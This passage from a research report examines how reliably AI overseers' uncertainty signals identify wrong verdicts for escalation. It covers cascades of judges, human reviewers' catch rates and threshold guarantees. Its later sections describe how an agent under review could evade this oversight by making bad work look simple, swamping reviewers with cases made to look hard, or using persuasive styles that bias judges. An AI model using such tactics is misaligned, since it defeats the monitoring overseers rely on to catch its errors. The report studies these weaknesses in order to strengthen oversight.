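With much longer reasoning, stated confidence also reached 0.88. Trace length can't explain the score at 200 tokens, because every question had the same reasoning budget. The content of the trace seems to matter instead. A second model given only the trace could report similar confidence, perhaps because the trace contained the alternatives the first model had considered.

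These AUROCs don't describe exactly the same answers, because each method produced its own and some were more accurate than others. Ding compared agreement and stated confidence on the same 50 science questions. Agreement correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but the sample was too small to show which signal was better, and the model gave usable confidence figures for only 39 questions.

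Stated confidence has also predicted overseers' errors. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, asked models for a verdict and a probability for each permitted label. The probability that GPT-6 Astra gave its verdict predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.89 on ordinary comparisons of two answers, 0.91 on harder ones and 0.83 on factual checks. The corresponding figures for Jev, which writes no text, were 0.88, 0.75 and 0.83. These results come from verdicts on other models' work, and there is not yet comparable evidence for trace length.

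A signal with a good AUROC can still leave many errors above a confidence threshold. On the ordinary comparisons, GPT-6 reported at least 90% confidence in 41% of its wrong verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53% of its wrong verdicts on the ordinary comparisons and 68% on the harder ones.

### Why reasoning can spoil token probability

Xu's fact-checking test showed that a model can assign a probability close to 1 to its final verdict just because its explanation has already stated that verdict.

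*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics. The score measures how well a signal ranks answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Stated confidence is the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

| Signal | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
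|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Prompting the model to reason made it more accurate but made token probability almost useless as an uncertainty signal. Agreement improved on most of the tasks, but on photographs of pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, agreement's score fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

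Welch and colleagues tested the explanation by hiding every mention of the final answer in 3,900 traces that contained it, then recalculating the answer's probability. The score for token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer traces generally went with lower confidence, so length did not cause the inflated confidence.

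When Althoubi fitted the six-signal formula to Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer probability changed from +0.129 with reasoning off to −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a higher probability therefore counted against an answer if the other five signals were equal. A higher probability might not predict errors on its own, because each weight depends on the other signals. Althoubi also gives no margin of error for the weights, and the 32-billion-parameter version had negative weights in both modes. Still, an operator can't assume that a higher probability makes a verdict safer without checking this on the same model and setting.

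### Wrong answers that coincide

Agreement between repeated attempts works best as a signal when wrong answers differ. If a model doesn't know how to solve a math problem, eight attempts may produce six different numbers, and that disagreement shows its uncertainty. But if all eight attempts give the same wrong number, the model looks certain.

Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n of the attempts are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

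C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong, three answering 12 and one answering 15. The four wrong answers form six pairs, and three of those pairs match, so the index is 0.5. It would be 1 if all four had answered 12 and 0 if all four had been different.

Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons, each of which used the same model weights in both modes.

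| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

A model gets fewer problems wrong when it reasons, and the ones it still gets wrong may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that they all go in the same direction.

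Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models got wrong in more than half of their attempts, from an average of 37% to 14%. Switching reasoning on should therefore reduce errors overall, but agreement may be less able to detect those that remain.

When an overseer has only two possible verdicts, all its wrong verdicts on a case are the same, so the collision index is always 1. If it approves a proof in nine of ten attempts, its agreement is 90% whether the proof is flawed or sound. The high AUROCs for agreement on open-ended mathematics may therefore not carry over to verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect".

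### Errors repeated in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that a model repeats every time. For each wrong answer, the researchers drew 15 more samples and checked whether they all meant the same thing. They then tested how well several signals separated right answers from repeated errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

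| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's internal states added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. It scored below chance because some right answers do vary, which makes them look more doubtful than the repeated errors. The drops in the other signals are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them.

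Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve. Tan and colleagues used models from before long reasoning became widespread. They did not establish why the errors repeat, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

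Ding found that a model's repeated samples often agreed on a wrong answer to GPQA-Diamond's science questions. Fifty-three students on a university course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results.

That 48% is not a reliable estimate for current overseers. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some of the questions may have wrong answer keys. The models also weren't trained to reason at length. Ding later repeated part of the test on 48 questions and recorded the versions. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than its smaller version, with average self-agreement of 89% against 82%, although both were right 48% of the time.

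Some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of questions. Changing the order between samples would expose some of this false agreement. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the better judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places.

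An overseer may also be confident when it lacks the information to judge. Li and colleagues asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether 200 general responses contained false claims, without giving them a reference text. The judges matched the human labels 53.5 to 56.0% of the time, but their average confidence was 0.91 to 0.96. Jev's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its own errors (AUROC 0.498). When the judges checked summaries against the source documents, they matched the labels about 69% of the time, although the two sets differed in other ways too. Some of the labels may also be wrong. In a separate sample of short factual answers, a human reviewer checked 26 apparent errors shared by Jev and GPT-6 and found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them.

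### Panels of judges

Different models may make different mistakes, so an operator can look for disagreement between judges. In *AsymmetryZero*, Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five models decide whether agents' answers met written criteria. On average, the panel of large models split 3–2 on 8.9% of decisions and the panel of small models on 30.7%. The small panel cost $0.0019 per decision, about 3% of the large panel's $0.064.

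A 3–2 split could be a useful reason to escalate, as Looram and colleagues suggest. But they had no verified verdicts, so they could measure only disagreement, not error. The small models applied the criteria less consistently, so many of their splits may reflect the models' weakness more than the difficulty of the case. Their majority verdict still matched that of the large models 84% of the time.

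Unanimity is weak evidence if the judges share their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

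Running one judge repeatedly provides much less independent information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. By the same formula, ten votes from a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to about 1.1 independent votes, and ten from MiniMax to about 1.4. Agreement between repeated samples, the best signal for solvers, may therefore be a weak signal for an overseer.

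Even a modest number of shared errors can make disagreement within a panel a poor guide to its mistakes. Suppose each of five judges is wrong in 10% of cases, including 3% in which the same misleading feature fools all five, and their other errors are independent. The majority verdict is then wrong in about 3.3% of cases, and 90% of those errors are unanimous. An operator who reviewed every split decision would find only one in ten of the panel's mistakes. About one unanimous verdict in 23 would be wrong, compared with about one in 59,000 if all the errors were independent.

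Judges may also disagree because one of them is more accurate than the rest. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that its best judge outperformed the panel, because weaker judges with similar errors could outvote it. The paper concludes that disagreement between models is an unreliable signal when their errors are correlated.

The evidence is mixed on how often models share confident errors. In the study by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B made the same repeated error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made one. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chance would have produced a match about a third of the time. The two measures differ because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with just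 three wrong options. A second model can therefore catch some confident errors, but its agreement doesn't rule them out.

### Errors the model finds easy

Trace length is most useful when repeated sampling is impractical, because measuring it requires no extra model runs. Devic and colleagues found that combining it with stated confidence can improve on stated confidence alone. Althoubi's results suggest that it adds little when several samples are already available, at least for question answering.

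Effort can't reveal a confident error because the model makes it without difficulty. A grader that has learned a false formula will approve a student's answer that uses it, and will write much the same trace as when it approves a right answer. The students Koriat tested were likewise quick and confident when the common answer was wrong.

These errors limit how well trace length can separate wrong verdicts from right ones. If 40% of an overseer's errors have traces just like those of its right verdicts, the highest possible AUROC is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.80. If each of those errors instead has a shorter trace than 70% of the right verdicts, the limit falls to 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.3), or 0.72, and a rule that escalates long traces would send that 70% for review before it reached any of those errors. To find them, an operator needs information that the overseer didn't have or didn't use, such as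 a reference answer, the result of running the code, or the verdict of a judge that doesn't share the mistake.

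## Would sending the hard cases to a stronger reviewer reduce errors?

Escalation reduces errors if wrong verdicts are common enough among the escalated cases and the reviewer fixes more verdicts than it makes wrong. Several cascades, in which a cheap AI judge passes doubtful cases to a stronger one, have met both conditions, but they selected cases by the judge's confidence, not by the length of its reasoning trace. Human reviewers may also catch far fewer mistakes than operators expect.

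Suppose an overseer gives 10,000 verdicts, 500 of them wrong, and the operator escalates the 1,000 with the longest traces. These contain 150 of the errors, about as many as a signal with an AUROC of 0.72 would find. The reviewer fixes 80% of the wrong verdicts it sees and wrongly reverses 2% of the right ones. It corrects 120 errors and creates 17, leaving 397 errors in total. The table compares this with reviewing a random 1,000 verdicts, and with using a reviewer that fixes only 14% of errors.

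| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors left if the reviewer fixes 80% | Errors left if the reviewer fixes 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 500 | 500 |
| Random 1,000 | 50 | 479 | 512 |
| Slowest 1,000 | 150 | 397 | 496 |

With the weaker reviewer, escalating the slowest cases achieves almost nothing, and reviewing random cases makes matters worse. In general, if a share e of the escalated verdicts is wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share f of wrong verdicts and spoils a share s of right ones, review helps only when

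f · e > s · (1 − e)

With s at 2%, a reviewer who fixes 80% of errors helps whenever more than about 2.4% of the escalated verdicts are wrong, while one who fixes 14% helps only above 12.5%. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 350 errors in this example, including the overseer's confident errors, because their traces weren't unusually long and so they were never escalated.

### How much do human reviewers catch?

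The 14% is close to what Anthropic measured in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

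How people handle the cases that the AI overseer gets wrong matters most for escalation. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If that rate held in practice, a person who checked every command auto mode allowed would catch about 5% of the dangerous ones.

The developer was studying its own product, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. They also didn't know that a particular command was suspect, whereas someone who receives an escalated case knows that it is doubtful and may look more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of permission prompts, so they seem to examine some requests more closely, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

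Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Escalating more cases can be counterproductive if the reviewer gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. A language model scored each action for risk, and the riskier ones went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed capacity, after which its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

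| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, so the best share of cases to escalate could be quite different in practice. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, which supports the direction of the effect, but they were far from perfect even at the start.

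Reviewer fatigue also affects where to set the trace-length cutoff for review. In the 10,000-verdict example, with a signal of the same quality, the slowest 3,000 verdicts would contain about 300 errors. A reviewer who still fixed 80% of them would leave 314 errors across all 10,000 verdicts. If the extra load reduced the share fixed to 40%, 434 errors would remain, more than if only the slowest 1,000 verdicts were reviewed.

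### Setting a threshold with an error guarantee

An operator can use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen level. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed such a procedure for AI judges that compare two answers. The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the risk of exceeding it, δ. The operator then runs the judge on the labelled cases and proceeds as follows:

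1. Start with a strict threshold that accepts only the most confident verdicts.
2. Count the accepted verdicts, n, and the wrong ones among them, w.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate R at which n verdicts would contain w or fewer errors with probability δ.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, loosen the threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

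For example, let α and δ both be 5%. If a threshold accepts 200 labelled cases and four are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the upper bound is 4.5%, so the threshold passes. With five errors, the observed rate is 2.5% but the bound is 5.2%, so the threshold fails. The bound is higher than the observed rate because the labelled sample may, by chance, contain unusually few errors.

Strict targets therefore require many labels. Meeting a 5% target requires at least 59 labelled cases accepted under the threshold, even if none is wrong. Graders as accurate as those of Vaugrante and Hagendorff already meet that target without escalating anything. A 1% target would require at least 299 accepted cases with no errors.

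Jung and colleagues tested the method on conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. They wanted accepted verdicts to match human preferences at least 85% of the time. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, each time using 500 labelled comparisons to set the thresholds.

| Method | Verdicts accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 verdict | 100% | 0% |
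| Accept GPT-4 when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Accept GPT-4 above a threshold whose observed error rate met the target | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Set thresholds by the upper bound, with cheaper judges first | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 was overconfident. Choosing a confidence threshold by its observed error rate met the target in only about half of the runs, because a threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases often misses it on another. Choosing the threshold by an upper bound on the error rate met the target in 91% of runs, consistent with the 10% risk of missing it that Jung and colleagues had allowed.

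The same procedure works with trace length, by accepting the shortest traces first. A poor signal reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. If an overseer makes many of its errors quickly, even the strictest length limit may fail, and the operator would have to escalate everything.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extended the approach to judges that decide whether a factual answer is correct. If a judge's probabilities for "true" and "false" are too close, it searches the web and judges again. If the new probabilities are also too close, by a separate threshold, it leaves the case for a human. The researchers used half of each 2,000-question dataset to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, dataset and answering model.

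Coverage was very low at strict targets. The table shows the results for the largest judge, Qwen3-14B, checking answers from a smaller Qwen3 model.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Coverage on trivia | Coverage on questions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

Much of this coverage came from the search. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 20% target, searching raised coverage from 7% to 82% on another set of questions. The second review used the same model, so the improvement came from new evidence, not from a more capable reviewer. However, searching left the judge less certain in 14 to 29% of cases.

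The guarantee has two weaknesses here. First, Badshah and colleagues searched many pairs of thresholds for the one with the highest coverage, but their proof covers only a pair fixed in advance. They also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. Second, another language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the guarantee limits disagreement with that model, which may make mistakes.

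### Cascades that helped and cascades that didn't

Li and colleagues tested a cascade that starts with the decision model Jev, which compares two answers in both orders and averages the results. If Jev's confidence is below 90%, GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing Jev's verdict. On 1,610 pairs not used to choose the threshold, the cascade sent 31.5% to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs Jev got wrong. The cascade was 93.4% accurate, compared with 90.9% for Jev alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone.

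The cascade could beat GPT-6, the stronger judge, because GPT-6 and Jev often erred on different cases. On 1,500 ordinary comparisons, GPT-6 was right on 54 pairs that Jev got wrong and wrong on 60 that Jev got right. Sending GPT-6 every pair would have added six errors, but sending it only the doubtful pairs reduced errors. On 350 harder comparisons, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors (80%) and erred on 9 of the 275 pairs that Jev got right. Both judges made the other 15 errors, so no threshold for sending pairs to GPT-6 would fix them.

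Li and colleagues also ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets on which Jev was weak. They first chose a threshold for each set from 100 labelled pairs. The cascade was 90.2% accurate, the same as GPT-6, while Jev alone scored 76.1%. But it saved only a quarter of GPT-6's cost because it had to escalate 74% of the pairs.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, also found that sending the first judge's uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge gave better results than sending the same number of random ones. Their first judge was a reward model, which scores answers while another model is being trained.

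Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, shows more directly how the gain depends on the signal. The models in this study chose actions in the video game Doom rather than judging other systems' work. Bailo passed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to a reasoning model, and counted a decision as correct if it matched a rule-based program's choice. The reasoning model was right 69% of the time on its own.

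| First model | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% escalated | Gain over escalating at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| doomGemma, trained on the game | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.03 |

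Kev 9B and Strands Decider were the most accurate of the models not trained on the game, but escalating by their confidence was no better than escalating at random. Across nine such models, each tested with two orderings of the answer options, the rank correlation between AUROC and gain was 0.87. DoomGemma had a good uncertainty signal but was already more accurate than its reviewer, so escalation made its decisions slightly worse.

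Bailo chose the best model and escalation rate on the same questions used to measure them. When the choice was made on half of the games and tested on the other half, the gain over random escalation was 0.13, or 0.08 with the answer options shuffled.

The most useful signal in Bailo's study mainly distinguished between kinds of decision. The base version of Laya was good at fights and bad at finding the exit, and its confidence reflected this. Among decisions of the same kind, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance. Distinguishing between kinds of decision was still enough to improve escalation because Laya's error rate varied so much from one kind to another.

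A signal that ranks cases better than chance can still route them badly. Ding simulated a cascade of three GPT-4.1 models on difficult science questions, escalating a question when a model's repeated answers disagreed. The cascade reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 34% for random escalation and 40% for using the middle model for every question. The largest model was no more accurate than the middle one, so sending it the hard questions did not help.

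Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to which cases a second opinion would change. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used the gap between a judge's scores to decide which cases to escalate, and captured 5% of the gain that perfect choices would have achieved. Asking the judge for a range around each score and escalating the cases with the widest ranges captured 26%. The paper attributes the 5% result to the score gap mixing uncertainty with prompt difficulty, a problem that trace length shares.

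### Does a threshold still work on new cases?

The error guarantee requires the labelled cases and the new ones to be independent draws from the same source. If an operator labels last month's short code changes and then applies the threshold to long contracts, the guarantee does not hold.

Some changes seem to do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. Accepted verdicts still met the target in more than 90% of runs, though coverage was slightly lower. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, when most of the top results had changed, and error rates stayed below their targets. But neither test covered the changes most likely to disrupt a token limit, such as longer documents, a different effort setting or a new version of the model.

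A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for one kind of case. Li and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from the harder comparisons, to choose a threshold for escalating cases from Jev to GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold was meant to keep accuracy within two points of GPT-5.6 alone. On new pairs, the cascade gained 0.82 points on the ordinary comparisons but lost 4.81 on the harder ones, because it escalated too few of them.

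They then simulated how many labels an operator would need when GPT-6 was the reviewer. Choosing a threshold by its observed loss led to a true loss of more than two points in 40 to 50% of trials, even with more labels. Allowing for sampling error, much as the upper bound does, reduced that share to about 5% with 96 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each type of comparison as well reduced it to 0.6%.

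Trace length transfers particularly poorly. Althoubi compared each signal's performance on MATH-500 with its performance on the other four benchmarks. Length's AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 across all eight models, and for six of them it fell more than any other signal's. But the average probability of the generated words became more informative for six of the eight models.

A formula that still ranks verdicts well on a new model family may misjudge how likely each verdict is to be right. Althoubi also trained the six-signal formula on one model family and applied it to others, and the ranking usually remained good. But on Olmo-3, the formula trained on Gemma-3 had an average gap of 0.343 between predicted and actual accuracy, compared with 0.097 for a formula trained on Olmo-3 itself. An operator who accepted every verdict rated at least 90% likely to be right could therefore get a very different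 error rate after changing models.

### Which doubts can another label settle?

An expert's label is most useful when the overseer is uncertain because it lacks knowledge. If the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts, another label only adds another opinion. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these two sources of uncertainty.

Suppose an operator has two posts and estimates, for each, that half of all experts would call it toxic. For the first post, the estimate comes from 100 expert labels, split evenly. For the second, it is only a judge's guess. The next expert label is equally unpredictable for both posts, but further labels could substantially change only the second estimate. After ten labels, the operator might learn that nearly all experts consider the second post harmless.

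Lail's method treats the judge's prediction as a certain number of expert labels, then adds the real ones. It learns that number from past labels. If the prediction is worth five labels and puts the chance of "toxic" at 60%, it counts as three "toxic" labels and two "not toxic" ones. Ten real labels, nine of them "toxic", would then raise the estimate to 12 out of 15, or 80%.

Lail first tested this on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. As real rolls accumulated, the estimated uncertainty from lack of knowledge fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the part due to chance stayed about the same. The model's stated confidence predicted its errors poorly. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 90.9 when the description contained no useful information and 14.8 when the description nearly revealed the answer.

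The second test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people. The judge predicted how the labels would divide, and Lail measured how much error further labels would remove if the operator could buy them for only 10% of the pairs. Choosing pairs by the judge's lack of knowledge removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the data do not show that the more elaborate method is needed.

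Current escalation signals do pick up some disputed cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each chatbot comparison. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority when the AI judges decided a case and 81.5% when they declined to. In Turan's set of agent actions, three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe.

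Trace length alone cannot separate these causes, since Kamath and colleagues found that models also write more about questions on which people disagree. An operator could tell them apart by having several experts independently label a sample of the slowest verdicts. Where the experts agree with one another but not with the overseer, a stronger reviewer could correct the error.

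## Can the party under review, or training, distort the signal?

Both the party under review and training can probably distort the signal. To get bad work approved, an agent could present it so that the overseer finds it easy to judge. Changes in training or settings can also weaken the signal unintentionally by altering trace length. No study appears to have measured how far an AI agent can weaken the link between an overseer's effort and its errors, so the evidence on deliberate distortion comes mostly from experiments with people.

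The agent writes most of what the overseer reads, such as a proof, a code change or the reasons for a command. The developer trains the overseer and sets how much effort it uses, and the overseer produces the trace. The agent can therefore affect the trace's length only through the case it submits, and it usually can't see how long the trace is. But if training rewards the agent for approved work, it may learn ways of writing that get bad cases approved quickly, even without seeing the trace or planning to deceive.

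### What an agent would gain

A bad case that looks simple gets a short trace, so nobody reviews it. In the earlier example of 10,000 verdicts, the slowest tenth contained 150 of the 500 errors, and reviewing those cases left 397 errors. Suppose agents learn to make bad cases look simple, and the slowest tenth now contains only 50 errors, or 10% of the total instead of 30%. The same reviewer would then leave 479 errors, which is no better than reviewing 1,000 cases at random.

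For this to happen, agents would have to move only 100 wrong verdicts, or 1% of all cases, out of the slowest tenth. If they moved 140, the slowest tenth would contain 10 errors, and 512 errors would remain after review, more than with no review.

An agent could also overwhelm the reviewer by making many sound cases look hard. Suppose the operator escalates every verdict that exceeds a fixed token limit, and the agent pushes 2,000 correctly judged cases over it. The reviewer now receives 3,000 cases instead of 1,000, but they still contain only 150 of the 500 errors. If the heavier load cuts the share of errors the reviewer fixes from 80% to 40%, and the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of correct verdicts, 497 errors remain after review. The operator could limit the load by sending the reviewer a random 1,000 of the flagged cases, but 479 errors would remain, which is no better than choosing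 1,000 cases without the signal.

### What it costs to fake

Signalling theory, a branch of economics, studies how people convey information that others can't check directly. Its central result is that a signal survives strategic behaviour only if faking it costs more for those with something to hide. For an agent that wants to avoid review, the condition is

cost of making a sound case look simple < benefit of avoiding review < cost of making a bad case look simple

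If agents gain more than they lose by making a bad case look simple, they will make both good and bad cases look simple, and a short trace will not indicate whether a case is good or bad.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) points out that a person's decision time is not cheap talk, because people who hurry make more mistakes. Slowing down has no such drawback, unless the opportunity might disappear in the meantime.

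This protection is largely missing in AI oversight, because someone other than the overseer bears the harm of a hurried decision. A buyer who decides too fast may lose money on a bad deal, but when an overseer reasons too little, its mistake may advance the agent's goal.

The agent must still write a bad case that passes, and how hard that is depends on how the overseer works. If the overseer checks every step of a proof, an agent with a false proof needs a flaw that the check will miss. If the overseer judges the argument by its fluency, polishing a false proof is no harder than polishing a true one. The signal is therefore harder to fake when the overseer's effort depends on the substance of a case rather than its presentation.

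An agent may be able to make a sound case look hard just by adding text. But the agent loses time while its work waits for review, so flooding reviewers with such cases makes sense mainly for an agent that has a bad case to hide among them.

### Do people disguise their hesitation?

People partly disguise their decision times when they have a reason to, but not well enough to make the times useless. Konovalov and Krajbich tested this with a bargaining game in which a seller names a price for a voucher whose value only the buyer knows. If the buyer refuses, the seller makes one last offer, with all profits reduced by 20%. A slow refusal suggests that the first price was tempting, so the seller can keep the second price high. Buyers can therefore gain by refusing quickly.

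In a simplified version of the game, where buyers can only be fast or slow, theory predicts that all buyers will answer fast once sellers can time them, so sellers would learn nothing from their decision times.

Konovalov and Krajbich had 90 people play 20 rounds in which sellers could see when the buyer had decided and 20 in which they couldn't. Timing made little difference in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, buyers whose timing was visible answered faster than buyers whose timing was hidden. But they still took longer to refuse good offers than bad ones, and sellers asked for more after a slow refusal. When the buyer refused the first offer, sellers earned an average of 13.7 units if they could see the timing and 10.7 if they couldn't.

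More practice might have improved the disguise. But Konovalov and Krajbich cite data from millions of eBay negotiations in which even experienced sellers' response times reflected how good an offer was. An AI agent could get far more practice than either group if its training included many rounds of review.

In an earlier experiment, people did not disguise their hesitation, but they had no reason to. In *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* (Frydman and Krajbich, 2022), 72 students took turns guessing which of two states was the true one. Each student saw the earlier guesses and a private hint that was right two-thirds of the time. Students who went along with the majority took 3.9 seconds on average if their hint disagreed with it and 1.9 seconds if it agreed. These times were much the same whether or not later players could see them. The students were paid only for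 their own guesses, so they lost nothing by revealing their doubts.

Later players whose own hint conflicted with the previous player's guess were more likely to follow the hint if that player had been slow. People therefore seem to read hesitation as doubt without being told to, which gives anyone with something to hide a reason to avoid hesitating.

The buyers and students in these experiments controlled their own decision times, whereas in AI oversight an agent has to influence a separate overseer. That could make disguise harder, but it also lets the agent prepare its case at length while the overseer's trace stays short.

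### Arguments that exploit a judge's biases

An agent that can change the verdict directly may not need to change the overseer's effort. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk in debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

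The debates were about detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a style meant to exploit a common bias: extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing that anchors later judgement. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

The manipulated style moved choices 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each style appeared in both true and false accusations, so the shift reflects the style rather than the truth of the accusations. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

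The average effect of such arguments is probably smaller, because Liu and colleagues first tried the debates on six language models and kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. But training an agent to win approval would also select for persuasive arguments, so the ones they kept may resemble those an overseer would face. The screening also shows that the text under review can sway AI judges as well as people.

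These results describe the judge's verdicts and don't measure the effort of reaching them. They still matter for the signal because a persuasive style could lead the judge to a wrong verdict with little effort, and a rule based on effort would miss that error.

### Changing length or doubt without changing the evidence

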